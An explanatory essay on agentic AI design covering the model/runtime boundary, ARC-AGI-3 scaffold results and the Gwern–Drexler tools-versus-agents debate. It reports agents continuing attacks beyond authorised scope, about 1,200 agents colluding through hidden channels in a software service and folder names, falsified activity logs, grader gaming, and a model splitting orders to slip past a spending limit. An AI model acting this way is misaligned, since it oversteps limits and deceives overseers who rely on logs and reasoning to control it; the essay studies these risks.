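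A program carries out any command that passes its checks, so any doubt about a command has to come from the model. That doubt helps only if it changes what the model does. *AI Safety* describes hacking tests in which Anthropic's models broke into the systems of three real organisations. The agents' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left the test machines online. One older model continued after recognising that its target was probably real, while a newer one stopped when it reached the same conclusion. In a separate incident at OpenAI, an agent noted in its reasoning that an attack was outside the intended scope, but concluded "We should continue" after noting that the task was impossible and that other agents were attacking too.

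Fatigue is a weakness that sometimes protects other people. Suppose that each attempt to talk a tenant into leaving has an independent 2% chance of success. A landlord who gives up after 20 attempts succeeds with probability

1 − 0.98²⁰ ≈ 33%.

A program that makes 500 attempts almost certainly succeeds. But people also approve things without reading them when they are tired, while a spending limit written in code works equally well at any hour.

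The last omission is legal responsibility. A program has no money, job or reputation to lose, so any liability falls on the people or companies that built it, sold it or set it running. The gym user learned only afterwards that the agent had cancelled a stranger's booking, whereas a human operator who did the same would at least have known at the time.

### The cut between model and program

*The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* (2026) compares scaffolded models with brains. Nervous systems evolved to control behaviour, and their predictions serve that control. Developers of language-model agents instead train a network to predict text first, then give it the means to act. The paper calls this arrangement *Cartesian agency*, after Descartes's division between mind and body, but uses the term for a boundary in software and makes no claim about minds.

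The boundary separates the *learned core*, which is the model, from the *engineered runtime*, which holds the tools, memory files, permissions, and rules for retrying and stopping. The two exchange only text and structured commands.

A predictor can serve as the core because much of its training text records the results of people's actions. A repair manual, for example, reflects what people learned from many failed repairs. A model that has learned to continue such texts can therefore propose steps that usually work without first finding them by trial and error.

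The boundary also makes the system easier to inspect. Each command crosses it in a form people can read, so developers can log, limit or block the command, or run it in a closed test environment, without retraining the model. They can also audit a scaffold's decisions to accept suggestions more easily than a human operator's, because the scaffold's rule is written in its code, while the operator may never explain their reasons.

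But the same boundary also limits what one call can pass to the next. If the model calculates that a different stock was almost as good as the one it ordered, that comparison is lost when the call ends unless it appears in text that the runtime keeps. The next call then has only the order to work from. In a brain, by contrast, the parts that predict, decide and act exchange signals continuously.

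*The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* identifies several consequences. Small changes to the format of a prompt or a memory file can noticeably change what the system does. A poor runtime can make a model look weaker than it is, so a minor repair can reveal abilities that nobody had tested for. The text that crosses the boundary may also be less informative than it seems, because a model's written reasoning can be plausible but have little to do with how it reached its answer.

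Inspection also works only if there is no other channel. In the OpenAI incident, agents were supposed to work independently on separate tests. From May 2026 they left notes for one another in a shared service for installing software, according to *AI Safety*. Rebuilding the service in July erased the notes, and the agents then started writing messages in folder names. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, which gave them a memory that the tests' designers had not provided. They also developed ways to make an activity record show a different command from the one they had run, and about 7% of the agents that investigators examined had tried this on a small scale.

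### The same model with a different setup

Scores on ARC-AGI-3 show how much the bottleneck can lower performance. This benchmark consists of turn-based puzzle games without instructions, so an agent has to explore, work out the rules, identify the goal and plan. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes two setups. The standard one lets a model carry forward notes it chooses to keep. The other uses a company-specific adapter that preserves the model's reasoning between requests in an opaque form and condenses long histories.

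Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with an adapter and 70.3% on the standard setup. The gap was wider for Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Argon, which scored 97.5% and 49.8%. The setup can change which model leads. GPT-6.2 Astra was the first to reach 100% with an adapter, but Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led on the standard setup with 81.2%.

ARC Prize also tested the earlier GPT-6 Astra at several levels of reasoning effort, which control how much the model reasons before it answers:

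| Reasoning effort | Standard setup: score and cost | Adapter: score and cost |
|---|---|---|
| Medium | 38.6%, $48,090 | 98.4%, $19,285 |
| High | 54.8%, $40,705 | 99.9%, $18,817 |
| Extra high | 59.3%, $37,317 | 98.4%, $18,147 |
| Maximum | 62.7%, $26,098 | 98.6%, $17,332 |

Going from medium to maximum effort raised the score by 24 points on the standard setup but made almost no difference with the adapter. This is probably because the model on the standard setup had to spend much of its effort redoing its reasoning from earlier moves. The adapter was also cheaper at every effort level.

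An older model showed a similar effect in July. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes GPT-5.6 Sol's improvement to keeping its reasoning and condensing its history. According to The Decoder, the new score was 38.3%. François Chollet, who devised the benchmark, accepted such settings as fair if they are general-purpose and every customer can use them. He acknowledged that companies are harder to compare when each uses its own settings, but thought this acceptable if they clearly report the settings and the cost.

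These are puzzle games, and the gap may be smaller in other kinds of work. But an evaluator who tests a model only in a simple scaffold could badly underestimate what customers will be able to do with it. Part of the adapter's advantage came from passing along reasoning in an opaque form, which made the better-performing system harder for outsiders to inspect.

### Gwern and Drexler on tools and agents

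Results like these give developers a reason to connect the model and its runtime more closely. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, Gwern argues that there is similar pressure to remove the human altogether, and gives two reasons.

The first reason to replace the operator is economic. By Amdahl's law, when a system has to wait for a person, the gain from removing that person grows as the rest of the system gets faster. Customers also want results more than advice. For example, a driver who asks for directions would usually rather be at the destination. Gwern accepts that laws, unusual circumstances and fear of rare disasters may delay the change, but expects the pressure to continue.

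The second reason is that choosing actions makes a system better at learning. Suppose a fault appeared in one of 1,024 successive versions of a program and remained in all later ones. A system that can choose which version to test starts in the middle, discards half the possibilities each time and finds the fault in ten tests. A system that receives test results in random order needs about 680 on average, because it usually has to wait for the results for both the last good version and the first bad one.

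Gwern adds a short proof that agents are at least as capable as tools. An agent can choose to only answer questions, so it can match a tool where action is useless and beat it where action helps. This assumes that the agent has enough data to learn which situation it is in.

The economic argument is the stronger of the two. In his learning argument, Gwern counts many things as actions, including a network's choice of which part of its input to focus on. A system can make such choices without pursuing any outcome in the world, and an operator with a predictor could also choose to test the middle version first. The proof shows what the best possible agent could do, but training may not produce an agent that knows when to leave things alone, as the gym user discovered.

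Eric Drexler argued for a different picture of advanced AI in *Reframing Superintelligence*, a 2019 report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* summarises it as general competence coming from a modular collection of services that assist people, rather than from agents that persist and act on their own. For example, one service might design a bridge and another might check the design. Each would stop when it had finished its defined task, and people would decide what to build.

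This answers part of Gwern's case, because a collection of services could do most of what a single agent can without any one service having a lasting goal. It also allows for some agents, and *Unfortunately, I think that tool AIs want to become agents* quotes Drexler as writing that the importance of concerns about agents is "assumed, not debated". Its weak point is that a program can call bounded services in a loop, just as an operator can call a predictor, and the combination is then no longer bounded.

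Since then, the market has moved largely as Gwern predicted. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page from a campaigning website, argues that the laboratories are working on agents because it makes business sense and users want them. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* presents its model as one that customers can trust with whole tasks, such as updating customer records or installing and testing software. Drexler's idea has held up better as an engineering proposal than as a forecast. Bounded services remain possible, and Scientist AI is a current attempt to build one, but few buyers seem to insist on them.

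The history also complicates Gwern's account, because developers built today's agents on top of predictors. The agents got much of their knowledge from training on a fixed body of text, and developers then used scaffolds and reinforcement learning to direct that knowledge towards tasks.

### When the model itself learns to plan

Leading models are now agentic. Developers train them to act over many steps by rewarding completed tasks. This training selects outputs for their effects, at least within the training environment, and a non-agentic model's training must not do that. An operator who uses such a model therefore has a system that can already plan, act and try again. The arguments about an operator and a model without goals apply fully only to systems such as base models and Scientist AI.

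Training a model for results can teach it to satisfy whatever measures those results. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Mowshowitz (2026) describes GPT-6.2 Astra as very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly and poor at working out what its user wanted, though this is one reviewer's judgment. Training can also teach restraint. OpenAI tested whether models facing a difficult or impossible task would go beyond their authorised target. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without its usual safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra never did. But OpenAI designed the test after its own agents had broken out, so its results are weaker evidence about kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has yet seen.

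Training can also move planning out of the scaffold and into the model's weights. Suppose the trading scaffold has a rule to retry a rejected order at most twice, raising the price slightly each time. The developer trains the model on thousands of complete trading sessions and rewards those that end with more money. Sessions in which the model responds well to a rejection tend to earn more, so training strengthens the computation that produced the response. Eventually the model handles rejections better than the rule does, and the developer deletes the rule.

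The same can happen to the choice of tools, the decision about what to save and the test for when to stop. Eventually the scaffold may do little more than call the model until it prints that it has finished. *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* describes this drift and predicts that it will continue unless somebody deliberately resists it. The boundary remains, since every order still passes through the runtime, but fewer of the decisions are made in readable code. An auditor who could once have read the limit of two retries in the code now has to run the system many times to estimate how often it retries and in what circumstances.

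The model's written reasoning can fill some of this gap, but it may become less useful. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that models that predict text better can also do more reasoning without writing it down, and that reinforcement learning can increase a model's control over what its written reasoning contains. OpenAI calls both abilities imperfect measures of how easily people can monitor a model, but concludes that monitoring through written reasoning will get harder as models become more intelligent. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make it possible to monitor AI systems are weakening.

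An auditor can still learn roughly where the planning takes place by removing parts of the scaffold one at a time. If the system keeps retrying after somebody deletes the retry rule, the model has learned to retry, and if it stops, the rule was causing the retries. The auditor could repeat this test for the memory, the list of tools and the stopping rule, although a model might behave differently simply because the format of its prompts had changed.

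Scientist AI's design tries to prevent this drift by keeping the agency in the scaffold. Rewarding a model for completed tasks moves planning into the model, and consequence-invariant training rules out such rewards. The drawback is that the scaffold has to do the planning itself or get it from another model, which may have been trained with the rewards that the predictor avoided.

Limits in the runtime remain useful wherever the planning takes place. A trading scaffold that blocks any order above $20 will do so whether the order came from a written rule or from something the model learned. But a model trained to make the account grow might learn to split a $100 purchase into five orders of $20. Each order would pass the check, and the whole account would end up in one company.
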